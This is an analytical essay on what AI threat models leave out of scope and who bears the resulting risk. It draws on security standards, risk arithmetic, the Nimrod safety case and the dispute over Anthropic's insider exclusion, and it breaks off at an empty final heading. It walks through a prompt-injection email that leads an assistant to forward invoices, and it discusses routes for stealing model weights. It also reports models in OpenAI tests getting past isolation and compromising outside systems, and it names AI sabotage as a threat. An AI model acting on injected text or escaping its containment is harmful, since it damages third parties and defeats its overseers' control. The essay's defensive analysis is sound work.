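# What AI threat models leave out of scope, and who bears the risk

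## What a threat model is and why it has limits

A threat model is a statement of what someone wants to protect, from whom, against which kinds of attack or failure, and under which assumptions. Engineers have long written them for networks and software. AI companies now write them too, both to keep outsiders from stealing or manipulating a model and to keep the model from helping someone build a weapon or doing damage on its own. No threat model covers everything. An exclusion is any actor, component or kind of harm that the writers leave out, whether or not they say so. The risk from an exclusion still falls on someone, perhaps a customer, a contractor or a member of the public who has never seen the document.

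Most of the vocabulary of AI threat models comes from computer security. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) defines a threat model as the information, computing power and control of the system that the designer assumes an attacker has. According to the paper, a threat model serves both to identify the threats that worry the designer and to "rule some threats explicitly out of scope", because a dedicated and resourceful enough attacker can defeat nearly any system.

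Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, defines a threat as a harmful action by an agent on an asset, meaning a thing of value. The agent can be a hacker, an ordinary user, a computer process or an accident. This broad definition is useful for AI, where the agent may be the model itself and the harm may come from a mistake.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, favours a narrower meaning of the term. She defines security as protecting a system from its environment and safety as protecting the environment from the system, and she places threat modelling under security. AI companies have not kept to that usage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes threat models in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as "the specific ways that models might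 pose threats". Both senses are now in use, so a reader may need to check whether a document means harm to the AI system or harm caused by it.

### A chatbot that reads email

Suppose a 200-person firm gives its staff an assistant built on an outside vendor's language model. The assistant can search an employee's mailbox, summarise messages, and draft and send replies.

An analyst would begin with the assets. The obvious ones are the mail and the power to send mail in an employee's name. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) sorts the assets of an AI system into eight types. One type, "inputs", includes what the user types, the earlier conversation, the descriptions of the tools the model can use, and the results those tools return. An email that the assistant fetches is one of these results, so text written by a stranger ends up in the same input as the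 employee's request.

The adversaries might include a stranger who can only send a message, an employee curious about a colleague's pay, a thief with a stolen password, or someone who works for the vendor. The stranger could send an ordinary-looking email with a line telling the assistant to find the latest invoice and forward it to him. A model that does not reliably separate instructions from data may follow that line, an attack called prompt injection. In the terms of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, the stranger can contribute to the input, which is a weaker ability than rewriting it but may be enough. A rule that the assistant follows only messages from managers would not help much by itself. Rescorla and Korver reproduce a warning from the email standard that even fairly casual users can make a message appear to come from somewhere else.

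The threat model also assumes, without proof, that the mail server is sound, the vendor does not leak the text it processes, administrators are honest, and employees read a draft before they send it.

With these, the analyst can draw a trust boundary, which separates the parts of a system that the designers trust from the parts they check. If the whole mailbox counts as trusted because it sits on the company's own server, the stranger's text is trusted too. If the analyst instead draws the boundary around each incoming message, the assistant may read the message, but nothing leaves the firm until a person clicks to approve it. This is less convenient, and it also shifts work to employees. An analyst who writes "employees review every draft" has moved a risk from the software to two hundred people. The analyst could also consider stolen laptops, a bribed cleaner or a flaw in the vendor's chips,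 but has to stop the list somewhere.

### Two older ways of drawing the line

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, publishes its documents as RFCs, each of which must contain a section on security. Those sections had been weak, so Rescorla and Korver wrote RFC 3552, which sets out what they call the Internet threat model. The model assumes that an attacker has nearly complete control of the communications channel and can read, delete, change or forge any packet of data without detection. Designers can generally assume that the machines at either end have not been compromised, because protecting an exchange when one of them has been is "extraordinarily difficult", although good design can limit the damage.

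That is a very large exclusion, but authors must state which attacks are out of scope "(and why!)", which in-scope attacks the protocol resists, and which it does not. They should also describe the residual risk, which is the risk that remains for the user or operator after safeguards are in place, for instance because someone implements the protocol wrongly or a related protocol fails. The assumption about end machines is not absolute. Where a break-in at one machine could lead to widespread compromise, as at a certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites), the designer should also consider that machine's own security and physical protection.

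Rescorla and Korver were stricter about firewalls. They argued that a protocol designer cannot safely assume a closed network, because protocols built for closed networks often end up on the open Internet, networks that look disconnected may not be, and insiders are already inside the firewall. An AI company makes the same kind of assumption when it takes for granted that a test machine has no internet access.

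Engineers later reconsidered the exclusion of end machines. An IETF draft memo calls for protection against endpoints that are compromised, malicious or serve interests other than the user's. The IETF's *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* suggests changes to RFC 3552 and notes that even closed networks can contain compromised machines. Because the original exclusion came with a stated reason, later critics had a specific argument to answer.

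Common Criteria is more bureaucratic, and more instructive about who bears the risk. The standard is still current, with the fifth edition of its first part published in May (ISO, 2026). A manufacturer who wants an evaluation of, say, an operating system writes a document called a security target, which lists the assets, threats and assumptions and divides the protective measures into two groups. Evaluators check the measures that belong to the product, but not those assigned to the "operational environment", which includes the room, network, staff and other software around the product. One of the standard's examples of an environmental measure is a requirement that administrators not behave maliciously. A buyer can write penalties into the administrators' contracts, but evaluators do not check whether the requirement is met.

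Evaluators also accept the assumptions in the security target as true, such as an assumption that the product will never connect to an untrusted network. Common Criteria says such assumptions "are not tested in any way". A manufacturer may make assumptions only about the product's environment, not about the product's own behavior, because the evaluation is supposed to establish how the product behaves. If evaluators lack the evidence to examine a third-party component, it is treated as part of the environment, with a written objective that it work as intended.

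The buyer gets a promise that the product will counter the listed threats if its environment meets the stated conditions. Common Criteria (2017), an earlier edition, therefore advises buyers to check that the listed threats match their own and that their site meets those conditions. Its examples of misleading products include a firewall that is secure only if everyone who connects through it is benign, and a PC operating system that is secure only on a machine with no network connection or disk drives. If a flaw turns up after the evaluation, the manufacturer may repair the product or rewrite the security target to exclude the flaw, but either change may invalidate the old result. In the cheapest grade of evaluation, the manufacturer need not describe the threats at all but must still list what the environment has to do.

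### The case for limits

A threat model needs limits because an analysis without them would never end. Khlaaf argues that nobody can tractably assess the risk of general-purpose AI models that lack a defined range of use, because they have too many applications and therefore too many risks. She recommends more scoping, and borrows from automated driving the idea of an operational design domain, which describes the specific conditions under which a system is meant to behave properly. Engineers can test whether a car drives safely on dry motorways in daylight, but they could never finish testing whether it drives safely in all conditions.

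Common Criteria justifies its division of labour partly on the grounds that checking every security measure may be too expensive to be feasible, and that it makes little sense to pay again for a check someone has already made.

Stating a threat model's limits also helps a reviewer check it. The 2017 edition of the Common Criteria requires a product's description to leave no doubt whether a given part is inside or outside the evaluation. The reviewer can then test what is included and dispute what is excluded, which a bare claim that a system is safe does not allow. Limiting the scope can also be the honest choice. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that developers often build on datasets and pretrained models while knowing little or nothing about how they were made. Developers cannot analyse what they cannot see, but they can state their assumptions about it and defend them.

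These reasons justify limiting a threat model's scope, but not any particular limit. The firewall that is safe only among friendly users meets all of these criteria, because its evaluation is finite, checkable and, if the manufacturer states that condition, honest. Whether an exclusion is defensible also depends on how much risk it leaves out and who can deal with that risk.

### The documents AI companies publish

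AI developers spread their threat models over several kinds of document. One kind is the frontier safety framework, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which is a company's standing policy on severe risks. It covers which dangerous capabilities the company watches for in its models and which safeguards each capability requires. Exclusions tend to appear in a framework's definitions and footnotes.

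A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. It covers one model at one moment, so it mostly leaves out tests that nobody ran and settings in which nobody tried the model.

A risk report periodically assesses the risk from all of a company's models, including those it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the company's current policy. Unlike the system cards, it weighs the safeguards together with the models and gives an overall judgement of risk. It covers four categories of catastrophe: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and research automated to the point where it upsets the balance of power. Such reports are limited partly by the choice of categories and partly by procedure. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic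 reports on the position as of a fixed coverage date, must include an internal model only if its risks significantly exceed those of models already covered, and may redact passages if it discloses each redaction. The policy also requires the company to publish its criteria for choosing threat models.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's earlier policy required a similar argument, called an "affirmative case". According to the public change log (Anthropic, 2026), once a model crossed a set threshold for automating AI research, the company had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals their developers did not intend, and explain how it had mitigated them. A safety case can exclude things through the wording of its main claim or through its assumptions. For example,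 a claim that a system is "safe for internal use" does not cover use by customers. Like a Common Criteria result, a safety case is conditional on its assumptions, so if one is false, the system can be unsafe even when the reasoning is flawless.

### Four ways of leaving something out

The plainest way to leave a threat out of scope is to state the exclusion openly, which lets anyone read it and object. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the scope of its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for its more dangerous models.

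A definition of harm can also put risks out of scope, less visibly than an explicit exclusion. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and other research. If an assistant leaked an entire firm's email, the harm would fall outside this definition, even if nobody drafting it had email in mind.

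Unstated omissions are harder to catch, because a reader has to know the system to notice them. The executive summary of Anthropic's February report lists filters against weapons misuse and the vetting of users exempt from them, but does not mention contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August report disclosed eleven months of contractor exchanges without those filters.

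Finally, a company can pass a duty to someone else, as a Common Criteria manufacturer does with the buyer's network. After incidents in other organisations' test environments, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* set out best practices for the outside partners who test the company's unreleased models. Passing on a duty can be reasonable, but it protects people only if the recipient becomes a risk owner, a party that knows it carries the risk and has the means to act on it. The two hundred employees with the email assistant would not be risk owners if nobody had told them that a message can contain instructions to the assistant.

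## How an exclusion changes the total risk

A safety claim depends on its assumptions, so "this model cannot damage outside systems during testing" usually means that it cannot do so if the test machine has no internet access. To estimate the actual risk of damage, a reader also needs to know how likely that assumption is to fail and how much damage would follow if it did.

Probability theory combines these in one line, where A stands for the assumption:

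P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

P(harm) is the overall chance of harm over some period, such as a year. The bar means "given that", so P(harm | A) is the chance of harm in a year when assumption A holds. Analysts who assume A estimate only this number. P(A) is the chance that the assumption holds, and P(not A), which equals 1 − P(A), is the chance that it fails. P(harm | not A) is the chance of harm in a year when the assumption fails, the case the analysts left out.

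*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the formula to estimates of very unlikely catastrophes, with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as its test case. In the paper, A stands for the whole argument being sound rather than for a single assumption. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the report is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. Even a report that finds a catastrophe impossible shows only that it is impossible if the report's reasoning is right.

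A flaw rate of one in a thousand is a generous assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large biomedical database if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the top ones. The choice of scope can introduce flaws. For example, someone estimating an asteroid's path has to decide whether to model only the Earth and the asteroid or include the other planets.

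### The arithmetic of a small exclusion

In a hypothetical example, a developer estimates a 0.1% chance of serious harm in a year if assumption A holds. There is a 2% chance that A fails during the year, and a 30% chance of harm if it does.

| Case | Risk from years when A holds | Risk from years when A fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.098% | 0.600% | 0.698% |
| In-scope risk halved | 0.049% | 0.600% | 0.649% |
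| In-scope risk removed entirely | 0% | 0.600% | 0.600% |
| Chance that A fails halved | 0.099% | 0.300% | 0.399% |
| Harm if A fails halved | 0.098% | 0.300% | 0.398% |

The total risk is about 0.70%, seven times the developer's own figure, and the excluded situation accounts for 86% of that total. A large project that halves the in-scope risk would reduce the total only to about 0.65%. Halving the excluded risk instead would reduce it to about 0.40%.

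Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values for the 2% and the 30% are very unlikely to be available in practice, but crude ones can be enough. In this example, the excluded risk is smaller than the in-scope risk only if A fails in fewer than about one year in 300. The developer may not know the true rate, but it can ask whether it has grounds to believe that A fails so rarely.

Another objection, that extra uncertainty could equally mean the risk is lower than stated, is fair for moderate risks. The correction is also small in those cases. If the in-scope risk were 10% a year, the same exclusion would bring the total to 10.4%. But when the in-scope estimate is very low, almost any estimate of the risk in the excluded situation would be higher, so including it raises the total. Exclusions therefore matter most in documents that report very small chances of very large harms.

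Real analyses also rest on many assumptions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a safety case arguing that a model lacks the ability to help much with cyberattacks. All seven parts of the fragment had to be true, so 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part. By the same multiplication, seven independent assumptions that each have a 98% chance of holding leave a 13% chance that at least one fails. Barrett and colleagues add that a different structure might do better, such as one with several separate arguments for the same claim. Ord and colleagues similarly conclude that a second, independent argument shrinks the unknown part of the risk but never removes it.

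### An attacker chooses the route

The formula treats the failure of an assumption as a chance event, which is reasonable for a power cut or a badly configured server, but a thief chooses between routes. Suppose that stealing a model by the route the company guards would put a burden of 100 on him, in money, time or risk of prison, and that a route outside the threat model would put a burden of 20 on him. He takes the excluded route. If the company raises the burden of the guarded route to 200, or even 1,000, he still takes the excluded one, so the extra spending does not protect against him. Raising the excluded route from 20 to 60 would triple his burden. If the guarded route stays at 100, it matters again only when the excluded route rises above 100.

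In the email example, a firm could spend its whole budget on passwords and encryption, and any stranger could still put an instruction for the assistant in an ordinary message at almost no cost.

Spending on the guarded route can even increase the total risk. Suppose the developer in the worked example halves its in-scope risk, but some of the attackers it blocks turn to the excluded route, raising A's chance of failing from 2% to 2.2%. The total risk is then 0.71%, slightly higher than before.

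This reasoning applies only to attackers who know about the cheaper route and can take it. Better protection of the guarded route does help against a criminal abroad who cannot easily become a trusted employee by next month, or an opportunist who may try one route and leave. The reasoning also does not apply to accidents, since they involve no choice of route. It does support some exclusions, because a company with good reason to think an excluded route costs an attacker 500 can leave it alone while the guarded one costs 100. But the company has to compare the two, and it cannot do that from a report on the guarded route alone.

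### When a better model breaks the assumption

The operating conditions that Khlaaf borrows from automated driving don't change as the car improves. A dry motorway, for example, stays dry. Assumptions about containment are less stable. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program, or an AI agent, away from other systems. Whether it holds depends on both the barrier and the abilities of whatever is inside. With the same configuration, a sandbox may be adequate for a model that cannot find flaws in software but inadequate for a later model that can.

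If a more capable model raised the chance of failure in the worked example from 2% to 10%, the total risk would rise from about 0.70% to about 3.1%. The in-scope estimate would stay at 0.1%, so a report limited to in-scope risk would give the same figure as last year's. A more capable model could probably also do more damage once outside, which would raise the 30% as well.

OpenAI has met this problem in its own tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which models got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were running with reduced safeguards so the tests could measure their full abilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety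 Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports OpenAI's later view that stronger models make in-house development and testing more dangerous.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) described safety cases as something the company is working towards. It said that one reason AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is that each level of capability brings new complexity. The threat can also change while the model stays the same, because attackers find new methods. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* when they argue for updated safeguards.

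An assumption of this kind should come with an expiry condition, because evidence that a sandbox contained last year's model does not establish that it will contain a newer one. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) has a comparable rule for military equipment. It lists changes that should prompt a revision of the safety case, including a new operating environment, use beyond the original design intent, a major change in technology and the contracting out of safety management.

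### Where the risk goes

An exclusion creates no risk by itself, but it changes where effort goes and what the analysis's conclusion means, and people then act on that conclusion. It does not necessarily move risk from the company to someone else. For example, suppose two firms run the same email assistant with the same settings. One firm's analyst puts dishonest administrators out of scope, and the other firm's analyst examines them. On the day the analysts finish, both firms face the same danger from their administrators. Their risks differ only later, when the first firm spends its security budget on other things and a manager who has read only the words "low risk" connects the assistant to the payroll system.

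Excluding a remote possibility may lower the total risk if an analyst would have spent half a year on it and can use that time to work on other threats.

Sometimes the risk passes to a party that knows about it and can act. The assistant's vendor might tell the firm in writing that the assistant does not screen incoming messages for hidden instructions, so the firm's security team might install a filter. This may be the best arrangement, since the firm knows its own mail better than the vendor does.

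If the vendor doesn't disclose an exclusion, or the security team doesn't tell employees about it, the risk passes to people who don't know they bear it. Outside parties are especially exposed. For example, Hugging Face suffered a break-in because the isolation around another company's tests failed.

The same failure also damaged OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and that risk had stayed with OpenAI. A company can leave a risk out of its threat model and still bear it. This is bad for its planning, but the company suffers some of the harm and so has a reason to correct the scope. That incentive is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, which seems the best reason to judge exclusions that affect them more strictly.

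Finally, the excluded risk may be too small to matter. If the assumption fails about once in a million years, it adds almost nothing to the total risk, even if each failure has a 30% chance of causing harm. The same is true if a second safeguard catches the failure, making harm about as unlikely as if the assumption had held. Many exclusions on a typical list are probably this minor, so a long list is poor evidence of a careless analysis.

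### Defeaters, and the loss of a Nimrod

Safety engineers call anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone that can "safely fly in current wind conditions", unless it meets unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building safety cases, covers both rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log that shows a supposedly isolated machine contacting an outside server. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, if the logging tool turns out to have been switched off, a clean log is no evidence that the machine is isolated, although it may still be.

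Every assumption has a defeater, the possibility that it is false, and an exclusion leaves that defeater uninvestigated. In the method as Barrett and colleagues apply it, a claim is "unsupported" while a doubt about it is neither confirmed nor refuted, and so is every claim that depends on it, up to the headline claim. The developer can remove the doubt by changing the system or the argument, or openly acknowledge it as a residual doubt, in which case someone has to assess the risk and explicitly accept it.

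Barrett and colleagues do not trust developers to find all the defeaters in their own safety cases, because a team that wants a particular answer is prone to test the easy things and overlook the awkward ones. They recommend bringing in challengers from elsewhere in the company, and then from outside it, to look for holes. OpenAI's guidelines include the internal part of this. Another team member must write a dissenting report on each safety case, and the training team must answer it, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

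Nobody did this work properly for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence project team had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

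The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fatal hazard was among these. At handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left that way. The ministry's team later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

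BAE Systems listed the hazard but left out the analysis, so this was not a clean case of scoping, though the effect was the same for the people relying on the safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the review, later listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of the whole regime, along with bureaucratic length and obscure language. The review recommended calling such documents "Risk Cases", a name that does not presuppose that the system is safe.

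### Six tests of an exclusion

We can draw six tests for an exclusion from this practice: someone has stated it; evidence supports the reason given for it; a risk owner has accepted the risk; someone would notice if the assumption failed; the resulting harm would be limited; and the headline conclusion repeats the exclusion. A clearly immaterial exclusion can fail several of these tests without much consequence, but an exclusion should meet more of them as the excluded risk grows.

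An exclusion is usefully stated only when the people who rely on the conclusion can find it. BAE Systems had the Nimrod fire hazard on file, which would have met only a lax version of this standard. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests listing assumptions separately, so that people with direct knowledge of the subject can dispute them well before the safety case report is ready. Gohar and colleagues, who drew sixteen documentation criteria from 46 papers, want every defeater recorded with its underlying assumptions and operating conditions. They have tried their format on only two systems, so it is more a digest of good practice than a proven method.

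The evidence needed to justify an exclusion depends on the reason for it. If a company leaves out an attack because the attack is rare, it needs some evidence of how often such attacks happen. If it leaves the attack to a customer, it needs evidence that the customer can deal with it. "Too expensive to analyse" may be true, but it describes the company's budget and doesn't show that the risk is small. The thirty years of safe Nimrod flights were some evidence of safety, but the permanent refuelling modification dated only from about 1989, so much of that record came from flights without it. Likewise, a sandbox's good record with weaker models is limited evidence that it will contain stronger ones.

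To accept a risk, its owner must understand it as well as sign for it. For the British army's equipment, the officer responsible for its use, called the duty holder, signs the safety case jointly with the project's safety lead, and signs again whenever it changes. The project remains responsible even when it takes an adviser's advice or complies with a regulator. The people who signed the Nimrod safety case had not read the work or did not know what was missing from it, so none of them had really accepted the fire risk. This test is limited when the harm would fall on the public, because they cannot sign anything and a company cannot accept a risk on their behalf. An exclusion that exposes them must therefore rely more on the other tests. A government or regulator might accept the risk for them, if it has the knowledge and the power to act.

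An assumption can fail without anyone noticing. UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, a copy of part of the review on a former servicemen's site, criticises managers for not monitoring trends in fuel leaks or analysing past duct failures. A duct on another Nimrod had ruptured in November 2004, which the review called a warning that should have alerted people. If nobody is monitoring, a year without reported failures is very weak evidence that an assumption held, and treating it as strong evidence distorts every later estimate of P(not A). Gohar and colleagues therefore ask for monitoring arrangements and a list of events that would prompt a reassessment. OpenAI's guidelines, in 卜's account, require a plan for pausing all affected training when a new problem might invalidate the safety case.

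AI misuse may be particularly hard to notice. Barrett and colleagues used language models in place of a panel of experts to estimate how likely various doubts about a template safety case were to prove justified. The estimates were 69% for the doubt that serious attacks may go undisclosed and 71% for the doubt that cyber risks may outpace monitoring. The method is new, and further work on the unfinished template might remove these doubts, so the figures justify looking into the problem but are too uncertain to treat as measurements.

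Bounding the harm means limiting P(harm | not A), which is valuable because it does not require predicting when the assumption will fail. The template that Barrett and colleagues studied relies on the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. That bound is useful if the world can tolerate seven days of the attack, but it does not apply to a stolen copy of the model, which the developer cannot switch off. On the Nimrod, no safeguard limited the harm once the fire started, and everyone on board died. A second safeguard can provide a bound if it does not rely on the same assumption as the first. Two monitoring tools on one server do not meet this condition, because both assume that the server has not been compromised.

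The final test is whether the sentence that busy people read states the conditions the risk estimate depends on. In the Ministry of Defence's definition, a safety case covers "a given application in a given environment", and the word "safe" means little without that phrase. When a project goes ahead with gaps in its safety case, the ministry asks how the people who need to know will hear of the resulting limits, how anyone will enforce them, and whether several limits might interact to make things worse. Instead of reporting only a 0.1% annual risk of serious harm, the developer in the worked example would do better to write that the risk is about 0.1% a year if test machines stay isolated, that isolation has perhaps a 2% chance of failing, and that its best estimate with that included is 0.7%.

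## Insiders and state attackers in the protection of model weights

A language model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The weights are stored in files, so a thief can copy them without altering the originals.

Most of a model's safeguards are separate from its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections around Claude Opus 4, which the company released that May. Separate AI models called classifiers check what users type and what Claude answers, and block material that would help with biological weapons. Other systems search past conversations for misuse, and outside researchers earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. These protections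 work only while the model runs on machines where Anthropic's controls apply, so a thief could run a stolen copy without having its answers filtered or an account closed.

A stolen copy of the weights retains the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but more training can remove it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) acknowledged the "likely ease of bypassing or removing safeguards via fine-tuning" (further training for a particular purpose). The company also cannot recall a stolen copy or repair it when someone finds a new way to misuse it.

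### The ASL-3 Security Standard

Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard once it could no longer rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic also had to meet the standard for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

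The policy defined "most" by listing the attackers the standard covered: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that attack widely with methods already in use. The standard left out about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, and state programmes that target Anthropic in particular, for instance by devising a new kind of attack or compromising an insider.

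Anthropic excluded these attackers because further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state that already employs weapons scientists gains little from a model that can bring a science graduate part of the way to their level. Anthropic expected the exclusion to end once a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, when it would need a stricter standard, ASL-4, to protect against theft by states.

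To meet the standard, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. One of them, two-party control, requires employees to log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval for temporary access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could send them out in about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second but would need about 93 days at one megabit per second, which gives defenders much longer to notice. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary, and they don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

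These controls also hinder attackers whom the standard excludes, since a spy employed at Anthropic needs a second person's approval like any other employee.

### The footnote of May 2025

Anthropic's list of covered attackers included "internal employees", but a footnote excluded some of them. Before May 2025, the company explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, widened the exclusion to every sophisticated or state-compromised insider. Eight days later, Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*.

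Anthropic classified insider risks as basic or sophisticated according to the insider's access to systems that process model weights, not the insider's skill or planning. A basic risk comes from an insider who has neither persistent nor time-limited access. A sophisticated risk comes from one who has persistent access or can request time-limited access. A resentful new engineer who can request an hour's access therefore counts as sophisticated, while a trained spy in the finance department counts as basic. The definitions overlap, because an employee who could request access but has not yet done so fits both.

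The changelog gives a separate reason for each danger that triggers the standard. For weapons, Anthropic's concern was large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this. It also thought the few employees able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk. For a model that could automate research, the main concern was that the AI would sabotage the company from within, which generally doesn't require theft.

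The danger from stolen weights depends on how many people end up with the model, not on how many could steal it. Only a limited group can reach the weights, while anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak, so the comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable up to a point. But one employee who publishes the weights could give an unguarded model to everyone able to run it, and the company could not patch this as it can a jailbreak. The ASL-3 report itself says weights need protection because theft would allow the long, repeated exchanges at the centre of the company's weapons threat model.

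Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". Outsiders cannot judge that without knowing how many employees could request access, and neither the policy nor the ASL-3 report includes that number. Given the timing, one might also suspect that the company could not have met the requirement as previously worded, but this is unconfirmed. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections and activated them as a precaution.

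A quick reader of the summaries could miss the change. The policy's executive summary describes protection against "non-state attackers", and the abstract of the ASL-3 report uses a similar phrase. An employee who steals the weights for money is a non-state attacker, but the standard does not cover him if he has the right access. The body of the report is clearer because it lists "basic insiders" as in scope and sophisticated insiders as out of scope.

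### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

Claude also runs in data centres that belong to other companies. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. The policy's security standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams and does not exempt those of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which host Claude. He wrote that such a team, with a senior executive's support, could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different computer. Protecting a machine's memory from someone who can physically handle it is extremely difficult. Anthropic had published a paper on the measures this would take, but in Habryka's view most of them were not yet standard practice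 in data centres.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. The ASL-3 report also requires hosting partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that the change put the scenario out of scope. He doubted that these companies had teams to steal from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability.

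This defence works only if "insider" includes people at other companies. Habryka said that everyone he had asked took it to mean Anthropic's own staff. By his estimate, the exclusion covered perhaps 50 to 100 people on that reading and 2,000 or 3,000 on the broader one. Karnofsky pointed to a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency that is based on authorised access rather than employment. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a similar definition from American policy on government staff, under which an insider uses "authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly" to harm national security. The paper argues that an AI model inside a government agency can present the same risk as a human employee.

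Karnofsky then said that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had such access, and he was unsure why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights". A data-centre technician may well have access to such a system without being authorised to access the weights, so whether the standard covers him depends on which definition is used.

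| Person | Policy's wording, if partner staff can be insiders | Karnofsky's reading | Habryka's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employee with no access to the weights or the systems that process them | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic researcher with authorised access to the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cloud technician who can reach the machines but may not touch the weights | Excluded | Covered | Covered, as an outsider |
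| Cloud employee with authorised access to the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Covered, as an outsider |

Karnofsky's reading is narrower than the policy's wording and easier to defend, but it raises Habryka's original complaint again. If the standard covers the technician, Anthropic has to be highly protected against him. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, while Habryka guessed that it would not be very hard with help from superiors. Neither was certain, and the evidence that would settle the question is in confidential arrangements between Anthropic and its hosts.

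The scenario seems unlikely. Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, and he did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He objected that a reader could not tell from the policy what the company had promised. He suggested an explicit exemption for the large cloud providers, a different word, or at least a definition. Such a change would have been easy for Anthropic, and Karnofsky said he would press for a clarification in the next version.

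A criminal group that bribes a technician or steals his login is a more ordinary danger than a plot by Google's executives. The standard covers organised crime, but under the broad reading it excludes the bribed technician. A company could then count the same theft as in or out of scope, depending on whether it looks at who ordered the theft or who carried it out.

### If the thief passes the weights on

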